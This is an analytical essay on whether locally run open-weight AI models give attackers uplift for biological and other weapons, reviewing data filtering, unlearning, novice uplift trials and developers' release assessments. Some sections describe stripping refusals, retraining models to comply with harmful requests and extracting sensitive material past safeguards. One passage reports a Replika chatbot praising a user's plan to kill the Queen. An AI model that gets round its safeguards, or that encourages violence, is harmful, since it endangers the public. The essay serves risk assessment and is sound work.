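A filter has to separate what to remove from what to keep, but much of what an attacker would have to understand is ordinary microbiology, chemistry or medicine. The sample of blocked terms that O'Brien and colleagues published includes "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "memory B cells", which appear in many harmless medical papers. Removing every text that uses such words would leave a model of little use to a doctor, but if those texts stay, the model keeps the background that most general explanations draw on.

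The study tested whether a filter could remove the knowledge covered by an existing benchmark. It did not examine whether that was the right knowledge to remove. Even if the benchmark results suggest the filter worked, the model could still give useful answers based on the science the filter kept.

Computer intrusion is an even harder case, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. A model without the knowledge to find such flaws would also be poor at programming, which few developers would accept.

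For fraud and harassment, there may be no particular documents to remove from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. Retraining these models to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than retraining unfiltered ones, and it was easier to get them to comply by putting a few examples in the prompt. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works much better for precise facts than for behaviour.

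### Working out what is missing

The remaining texts may also contain enough clues for a model to infer a missing fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If it retains the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can easily deduce that Fuji is a volcano. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" when the remaining facts imply the removed one, and "deep" when they don't.

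Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested how many such clues survive in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, two models about the size that home computers can run. They chose 100 facts about the Harry Potter novels that each model had learned, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. The researchers erased only the chosen facts, using five methods, and scored how far this broke the chains of other facts that implied them, from 0 (intact) to 1 (broken). Scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.84 for Qwen and from 0.11 to 0.57 for Gemma.

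Erasing every fact in the chains as well raised most scores above 0.9. But with two of the methods, Gemma then lost all the neighbouring facts the researchers checked and scored zero on a reasoning test. Erasing only enough facts to break each chain did much less damage but left more of the clues in place. The study tested erasing facts after training and measured whether clues survive, not whether the model puts them together. Still, a developer who filters data faces a similar choice about how much of the surrounding subject to remove.

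*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models put clues together. Its researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only on the distances between known cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337". When asked which city a name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, although no training text had identified any of the places and the model wrote out no reasoning. The larger GPT-4 did better on the tasks given to both. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, and the researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to do anything complex enough to be dangerous. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) also found that models struggled to combine facts from training into new ones, but that the same reasoning was easy when the facts were in the prompt.

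Those results are two years old and concern inferences that a model makes without writing out its reasoning. Current small models can write pages of reasoning before they answer, recalling related facts and then working from them, so they are probably better at this than the 2024 tests suggest. But reasoning helps only when the missing fact follows from others. A general principle often does, while a measured quantity or a surprising experimental result usually has to come from the document that reported it. Similarly, Maiwald and colleagues found in the protein study that their models relied on data from a viral family to model it well, and didn't readily generalise from other families.

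### Texts and models outside the filter

Retrieval can give a model access to a textbook that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues remark that a model probably adds little when a search would supply the missing information, because a person could have run the same search. This repeats the library view, which leaves out the model's help with understanding the text. Filtering still removes the model's ability to answer from memory and to tell the user what to look for. A beginner would probably miss the second of these most.

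Other developers may not filter at all. O'Brien and colleagues report that several large companies had said by 2025 that they filtered their training data, but none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result, so outsiders can't tell how careful the filtering was. An attacker needs only one capable model whose developer left the material in, or added it on purpose, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Training a filtered model on an unfiltered model's answers, which is called distillation, could also restore the missing knowledge.

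### The case for filtering anyway

Supporters of filtering can accept most of these limits because they aim to remove only the narrow, rare material most directly useful for making a weapon. The *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that a filter can be fairly selective. When the classifier put ordinary biology back into the final selection, scores on dangerous knowledge hardly changed. Honest users of a small model also lose little, since it would have retained such rare details poorly anyway. For the same reason, removing them from a small model has less benefit than removing them from a large one.

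Filtering also works well with other safeguards. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and those that had never seen medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary requests. Recognising an unfamiliar subject seems to be easier for a model than telling good questions from bad ones within a familiar subject. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could release the filtered version to everyone and give trusted users access to a fully capable one, so that researchers would lose less capability.

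The computing needed to restore filtered knowledge to a model is cheap, but an attacker also has to know what is missing, collect it and run the training. Someone who can do all that has less need of the model's help. It is unclear how much these steps would hinder an attacker. In the medical experiments, a general collection of medical papers was enough to restore the models' skill at predicting such papers, and O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dangerous collection relates to what a model learns from it. Until a skilled person does the work and shares the retrained model, a filter is most likely to hold back a beginner working alone, and it costs the developer very little.

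## What people have managed with written guidance

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States government, asked two young physicists to design one using only public sources. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might one day have the bomb. It tested how far someone could get with public text, which is much the same question people now ask about AI models that run on laptops.

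### Three physicists and the open literature

The National Security Archive (2025), an American research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the rules for two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. They could read anything unclassified and get help with computing, but had to avoid all classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. By December 1966 the project had taken about three person-years, and the physicists had a final draft of their report.

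They believed their design would work without a test explosion. Dobson later recalled a senior Livermore scientist telling them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department notice from the time also called the design workable.

The surviving documents give less reason to think the design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that government censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation, and that what remains is mostly critical. Livermore's calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and its reviewers thought confidence in the expected size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that nobody outside the government has evidence that the design would have worked, but he doesn't conclude that it would have failed.

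Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment left out the hardest part. According to the project's report, the plant to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, placed the physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. He thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that real understanding was much harder to pass on.

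The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that very able specialists can turn public literature into a detailed plan. It had no group of beginners, and it couldn't show whether the plan would work in practice. Most early studies of chatbots couldn't show that either.

### Plans on paper

In Gopal and colleagues' 2023 hackathon, 17 people spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Some knew no biology and others were graduate students in related fields. They questioned the ordinary Llama 2 model and the altered version side by side. Nobody worked out a complete plan, though one person came very close. All but one participant found the altered model much more helpful.

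The researchers later asked the altered model for the items that participants had missed, and it supplied every one when asked the right question. Participants had got less out of the model than it could give, partly because they didn't know what to ask and partly because it made up references that wasted their time. The hackathon lacked the internet-only group that 1a3orn had asked for, so it couldn't measure uplift.

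In a study for RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had fifteen small teams play the part of attackers and write plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans, and the difference between the two groups' scores was small enough to be due to chance. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a summary of the study, adds that every plan fell between "untenable" and "problematic", so neither group produced a workable plan.

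Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither the RAND study nor another early experiment was conclusive, and thought they were mainly useful for helping researchers design better ones. OpenAI ran a larger test in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom had GPT-4 as well as the internet. According to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the test found mild uplift at most, and the result was no longer statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

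### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

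All participants had four hours of training in how to use chatbots before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to one of two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, online textbooks, scientific papers and videos, but the organisers blocked AI tools. The 77 people in the AI group could use the same resources and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

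The trial ran for 39 sessions of four hours each, in a fully equipped laboratory. It had five tasks, which together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

1. measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
2. keeping human cells alive and growing
3. assembling pieces of DNA
4. producing a harmless virus
5. measuring genetic material

Participants worked alone and could repeat a task as often as they liked. They received safety training, a goal for each task and a list of supplies that included things they didn't need, but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

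The main measure of success, which the researchers registered before the trial, was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet arm (6.6%). This difference could easily have arisen by chance, and there was no statistically significant difference on any individual task among all 153 participants.

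The secondary results, however, mostly favored the AI arm. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI arm also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm reached every step except the last one in the DNA task, which more people completed without AI.

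Because there were few successes, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success, but a threefold increase is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered.

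The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the central tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of that summer, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

One of the trial's senior researchers also works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and discussed the trial's lessons in a post for METR (2026). The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But the post also describes limits to what the trial can show. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and four new frontier models came out while the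 trial was running.

### The wrong pieces of DNA

The main result fitted the prediction from scholars of tacit knowledge that models could pass written tests but couldn't give beginners practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, looked more closely at the AI arm's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on the DNA task, whose first step can be done entirely on a computer. Participants had to work out which of a set of DNA pieces would fit together to make each of two targets, and by what method.

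The original paper counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right pieces, but many of them had asked for other pieces too. The count made it look as if nearly everyone had a sound plan and then failed at the lab work. The notebooks showed which pieces people had used in their last attempt.

| People in the AI arm | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
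| Requested materials for the DNA task | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right pieces succeeded, or 21%. On the new count, 12 of 29 did, or 41%. More than half of those who requested materials had a plan that could not have worked, however skilful they were. In the conversations, the models had often given incorrect advice.

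Of the 29 people who started with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 failed. If all 60 had started with one and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues make clear that 41% is an upper estimate, because the people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or better informed than the rest, in which case fewer of the others would have succeeded.

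The 41% also comes from the AI arm alone, so it doesn't measure uplift. It helps explain why AI didn't raise the success rate, and it fits the odd result that the internet arm finished more often only on the DNA task. A confident wrong answer may have stopped some people from looking further.

### Practised hands or better advice

The same data can support both explanations for the trial's result. People who stress tacit knowledge can point out that participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. Sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. In the cell task, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that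 AI would have helped them.

The other reading is that the models weren't good enough yet. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope much better with the badly worded questions that beginners often ask. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, a trial with newer models could find more uplift, even with equally clumsy participants.

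SecureBio had already challenged the idea of a skill barrier in a separate essay, *The Myth of the Tacit Knowledge Barrier*. It still accepts in the reanalysis that know-how "goes a long way toward making any biological protocol work," and it compares a written procedure to a recipe book, which can't make its reader a great chef. Its concern is that someone who keeps getting feedback from a model could reach the much lower standard of being good enough.

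The cell task may be the strongest evidence for that view. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard, because people usually learn such work from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet arm taught themselves. Evidently, people can learn some of what specialists call tacit knowledge from videos and repeated attempts. But this result weakens the case for fearing chatbots in particular, because those people learned the task without one.

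The trial provides little evidence about the tacit knowledge that, in Ouagrham-Gormley's account, belongs to teams and organisations. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. They also split the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them, so nobody had to carry one product through from start to finish. Better advice about DNA would remove only one cause of failure from a real project.

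So the reanalysis weakens the claim that hands-on skill explains the whole result, but it doesn't show that skill is unimportant. The next trial should help to distinguish the effect of skill from that of model errors. If newer models produce a larger share of workable plans and successes rise too, the model-error explanation gains a lot of support. If successes don't rise despite the better plans, the problem was a lack of hands-on skill.

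Such trials are slow but not impossibly expensive, and skilled organisers are harder to find than funding. METR puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark, and says a team of four had to concentrate on it for more than a year.

In an earlier, smaller trial at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a simpler biological task, half of them using an AI model. Gupta and colleagues describe a trend in favour of AI but say the study was too small to confirm it.

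### Work that stays on the screen

Beginners seem to gain much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting and longer tasks that involved programming. Some novices used the internet alone and others had a choice of frontier models, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

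Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models, although these were ordinary commercial models with safeguards.

The samples were small, however. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered most of the written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it, so most of the answers reflect the abilities of only those ten. The other 47 participants had a technical background and could program, and each typically did only one long task. Some participants also had experience of testing language models, which the average beginner lacks.

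The multiplier also sounds more impressive than the scores behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives the accuracy as 5% without models and 17% with them. The published multiplier of 4.16 differs from the ratio of these rounded figures, about 3.4, because it comes from a statistical model. The improvement is large, but people using the models were still wrong about five times out of six, which is far too often for a long procedure in which most steps have to be right.

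The models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. The novices ignored good answers or asked questions that didn't bring them out. The same thing happened at the 2023 hackathon. This suggests that a model's test score overstates what a beginner will get from it today, but also that beginners could get more from the same models by learning how to use them or when to trust them.

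Prior knowledge may matter too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology could benefit more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience affected how much AI helped with cell work, but nearly all the participants were inexperienced and the trial was too small to show much about subgroups. None of the studies has tested trained biologists, who could make the most use of good advice, on laboratory work with and without a model.

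A much larger planning exercise had more mixed results. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had 527 people with limited scientific education write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used public tools such as search engines, a second used an unreleased frontier model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on another day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

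The researchers counted a model as giving material uplift only if it raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale, and by more than chance would explain, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that test, and Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters until those plans no longer met it. Biology showed the least cause for concern. In chemistry, the experts judged that 69% of the assisted plans reflected expert-level instruction, yet the plans were not technically better than those written with a search engine. Expert-level instruction from a model can add little if the user could have learned enough elsewhere to write the same plan.

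Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the experts' scores are estimates of what would happen if somebody did. Zhang and colleagues also chose their tasks to have answers that people could mark. None of these trials covered breaking into computers, so their reassuring findings about laboratories don't apply to it.

### What a small model would change

These studies provide little direct evidence about small local models. Gupta and colleagues compare 11 human studies from 2023 to 2026, including their own, and name no model that would fit on a home computer, though they leave two of the model entries blank. Participants mostly used commercial models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The hackathon's Llama 2 had open weights but was too large for a home computer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a tiny trial that gave novices open-weight models but tested only plans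 on paper. There seems to be no published trial in which beginners did laboratory work with a small local model.

The 2025 laboratory trial is probably the nearest substitute for a trial of current home models, which have trailed the frontier by roughly a year. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, scored 43.8% on the virology troubleshooting test, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Meta reports 37.0% for Muse Glimmer, a home model released a year after the trial. If Meta ran the test in a comparable way, a good home model now gives troubleshooting advice nearly as well as the models in the trial, which did not clearly help participants with laboratory work.

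The comparison probably makes the small model look better than it is, because a small model stores fewer of the facts that appear in only a few documents and tends to invent them instead. Hong and colleagues report that even the frontier models of 2025 often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. A novice using a small model would presumably meet more such mistakes and be no better at spotting them. Participants in the trial could also check one company's model against another's, which someone who relies on a single offline model for secrecy can't do.

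Removing refusals, the main attraction of a local model, would not have changed these results much, because the safety classifiers were already off in the laboratory trial and the novices in the computer study mostly got what they asked for. An altered small model would therefore give an attacker roughly the help these participants had, with more privacy but also more errors.

This may not stay true for long. Choosing pieces of DNA from a supplied list depends more on careful reasoning than on remembering rare facts, and of all a frontier model's abilities, reasoning reaches small models soonest. If the frontier models of 2026 no longer make the mistakes that spoiled so many plans, home models could stop making them in 2027 or 2028. A trial with today's frontier models is worth running now because it could give early warning of what home models will be able to do a year or so later.

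Timing is a particular problem for open-weight models. METR suggests running a large trial about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between, but only where a developer can still reverse its release decision. The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out the following February. If it had tested a downloadable model, people would have had copies for months before the results came out.

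### Chatbots in real attacks

Before chatbots, most people who tried to cause mass casualties with unusual weapons failed. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. Someone released one in 23 of those plots, and none caused 100 or more casualties. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 ended in the use of an agent and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. The known cases in which attackers consulted a chatbot involve much simpler weapons.

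On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. At his sentencing in London in October 2023, the court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it later called his plan wise. The chatbot encouraged him, and he needed no technical help to use a crossbow. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, considers such encouragement a greater danger than the supply of facts.

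Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. He shot himself before it exploded. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. Livelsberger was in the army's special forces and already had experience with weapons, and nothing the police released shows that he would have failed without the chatbot.

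In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to a federal criminal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions. Prosecutors accused Park of sending him large quantities of chemicals for making explosives, but Park died in custody before a trial could test the accusation. If it was true, Bartkus also had a person's help with materials. The public record doesn't show which of the chatbot's answers he used or whether he could have found them with an ordinary search.

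These cases show that people planning violence do use chatbots, but not how much difference the answers made. None of the three involved a biological weapon, and none is confirmed to have involved a local model. Replika and ChatGPT run on their companies' servers, and officials did not name the application in the Palm Springs case.

Local use would be harder to discover because any record the software saved would be only on the laptop, and investigators would have to find the machine and think to look.

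## How developers judge whether a model is safe to release

Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Meta, the Swiss research project Apertus and the company Reflection each published a safety assessment of open-weight models. All four concluded that releasing the weights would add little or nothing to existing dangers. But they tested their models in different states and against different baselines, and only two of the five models would run comfortably on a home computer.

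### The marginal-risk test

All four assessments rely in some form on marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

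1. Specify the threat, meaning who would misuse the model and how.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Work out what defences already exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the extra risk from releasing the weights.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought the debate had become so heated partly because studies covered different steps of the framework. NTIA also considered marginal risk in its report later that year, and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions.

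The framework lists what a developer should examine, but *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that it sets no exact criteria. It has no threshold for how much added risk is too much. Developers have also changed the baseline from the one in the second and third steps, which describe a world without open models. OpenAI, Meta and Reflection all compared their new models with open models that people could already download. That test is easier to pass, and it gets easier with each open model released.

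### Testing what an attacker would use

An attacker can modify an open-weight model after its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers retrained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored higher than their 20% estimate for human experts. A developer who only counted refusals would have thought the model harmless. According to Wallace and colleagues, the 2024 reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated harm this way.

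The researchers' worst case was an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. They taught one version of the model to search the web and answer biology questions, and trained another on 264 practice hacking challenges.

The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every in-house biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of danger, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hacking practice made little difference. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

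According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before release whether attackers could retrain the model to reach the High level and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that attackers could not. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored the same or nearly the same on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small.

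That verdict was reasonable for August 2025, partly because the researchers retrained only gpt-oss, which exaggerated the gap between it and three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. But the result on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting should have carried more weight, because a clear gain in troubleshooting may matter more than several ties on textbook knowledge. Biologists wrote the test from protocols they had used themselves and that do not appear online, and gpt-oss outscored all three models by more than chance would explain, even before retraining.

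### Three later assessments

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code with three larger open models: gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges, about as many as the others, and did not take full control of any of 10 practice machines. On virology troubleshooting it scored 23.8%, close to the human experts' 22%, while gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%. Meta rated the risk "moderate" and concluded that the model added no frontier risk beyond that of models already available.

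Meta did not retrain the model as an attacker might, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason, since a user without that expertise can download a version someone else has altered. The omission may not have changed the result much, because Meta saw few refusals in its biology tests, but the tests still don't measure what an attacker could gain from extra training. Meta says it plans to explore such retraining in future.

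Apertus 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) ran manual tests in five languages on versions with the refusals removed. They also gave access to outside evaluators, including the Swiss government's Spiez laboratory, which specialises in nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The altered models produced realistic-looking instructions for weapons, but none of those the testers examined was sufficient on its own or went beyond what is available on the web. Xu and colleagues say the models' main protection against malicious use is their limited ability, not their training to refuse.

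Apertus has the most stable baseline of the four, but the finding covers only a moderately skilled person making a weapon at home. The testers left out biological and nuclear weapons because of the equipment and materials these require. In effect, they assumed the library view's main premise, that physical obstacles matter most, instead of testing it. The detailed criteria are also secret, understandably, because they could help an attacker.

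### The Beam trial

Beam is far larger, with 501 billion parameters. Reflection compared it with 12 other open models on six biology tests, where it ranked from first to eleventh. The company also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, with no other help. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria.

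Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, and that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability is "immaterial" compared with existing open models.

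The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't measure uplift directly. Participants who scored zero with a model can't have gained anything from it on that scale, but the score of 56 is harder to interpret because nobody knows what that person would have scored with a search engine. An attack needs only one such person, and a group of ten could easily miss them. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, a group of ten would contain no successes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

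Refusals may also have lowered Beam's scores. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection doesn't mention removing the refusals for the trial. If it left them in, an attacker using a copy without them might do better than these participants did. The trial is therefore weak evidence of which model is safer, though it suggests that most complete beginners make no progress in an afternoon with either.

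### Which models fit at home

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Version tested | Compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | Retrained for maximum danger | o3, open models and human experts | Small added risk |
| Code World Model | 32 billion | 16 GB | Ordinary version | Three larger open models | No added frontier risk |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 billion and 70 billion | 4 GB and 35 GB | Refusals removed | The web | Nothing beyond the web |
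| Beam | 501 billion | 251 GB | Refusals in place for the biology tests | 12 open models | "Immaterial" |

The memory figures come from the simple formula, and real files are larger. The larger Apertus model, for example, takes up about 53 GB in a compressed version that works well. Code World Model and the smaller Apertus fit on a gaming card, but the other three do not. OpenAI released a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which fits easily, but Wallace and colleagues retrained only the larger one because it was more capable. If the stronger model stayed below the High level, the weaker one probably did too.

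The choice of baseline matters more for small models. At 4 bits, Qwen3-Coder needs 240 GB, so people who want to work privately on a gaming PC can't comfortably use it. For them, the right baseline is the best model that already fits on their machine. Meta reports that Code World Model outperforms open models of similar size on software engineering, so it added something for home users even though it added nothing to open models as a whole. Its poor hacking results suggest that this addition wasn't dangerous. But a stronger small model could pass a comparison with all open models and still give home users an ability that had previously required a server.

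Makers of the best-known small models publish uneven evidence. It includes the refusal rates for early Gemma and Llama models and Meta's biology scores for Muse Glimmer, which Meta presented alongside those of the larger Kimi K3. Other developers fill some of the gaps by testing rivals' models. Reflection found that Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of high-risk biological requests, the highest rate among the 13 models it tested, but an attacker could remove those refusals. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on a proxy benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where it scored 45.8%, compared with 53.5% for the smaller Apertus model. Of these tests of home-sized models, only the Apertus ones used versions that the developer had deliberately altered to comply, and their published findings leave out biological weapons.

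### Ten small steps

Risk can build up when developers compare each new model only with the last. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 in every 1,000 determined novices could complete some dangerous project with books and a search engine. Developers then release ten models, each of which enables two more people in 1,000 to complete it than the one before. Every release meets their shared rule, which allows a model if it adds no more than two successes per 1,000 compared with the best model already available.

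| Release | Successes per 1,000 | Added since the previous release | Added to books and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Ninth | 28 | 2 | 18 |
| Tenth | 30 | 2 | 20 |

Every release passes, yet the number of successes has tripled from 10 to 30. The same increase in a single release would have been ten times the limit. A percentage limit is looser still. If each model may add 20% to the last, ten releases could raise the number from 10 to about 62.

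Wallace and colleagues warn of this possibility and recommend looking at absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The baseline has already risen a good deal. On a 200-question test of molecular biology, the best of Meta's comparison models scored 47.4%. Reflection's best comparison model, tested about six months later, scored 59.3%. A new model that scored 59% would have beaten the best comparison model by nearly 12 points in Meta's assessment, but only roughly matched it in Reflection's. Because these are test scores, not successful attacks, they don't show how much the danger grew.

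Measurement error makes small improvements easy to miss. Meta's best comparison score on that test had a margin of error of about six points either way, so a model could be several points better and still appear no better than the rest. Beam came first on a test of knowledge about human pathogens by 0.3 points, or one answer in 300, which is too small a lead to show that it knows more. Models with no clear difference in score may still differ in ability, and a series of real gains can go unnoticed if each is smaller than the margin of error.

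### Whether to refuse the tenth

On these numbers, the tenth developer can correctly reply that withholding its model would achieve very little. People can already download the ninth model, so withholding the tenth would keep the number of successes at 28 instead of 30, and honest users would lose a better model.

But every earlier developer could have said the same, so anyone who accepts the argument will never refuse a small step. Together the steps raised the number of successes from 10 to 30, and no developer ever had to decide on the whole increase. Refusing can also achieve more than the reply implies. If the tenth developer holds back, the best available model stays at 28. An eleventh model at 32 would then add four and fail the test, whereas it would have passed if the tenth had been released. One refusal could therefore stop the series if the other developers follow the rule, but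 if one of them ignores it, the refusal only delays the increase.

The reply also depends on the tenth step being as harmless as the others, which may not hold because small benchmark gains compound over a long project. If a model's accuracy at each of ten stages rises from 90% to 93%, its chance of getting all ten right rises by 13 points, from 35% to 48%.

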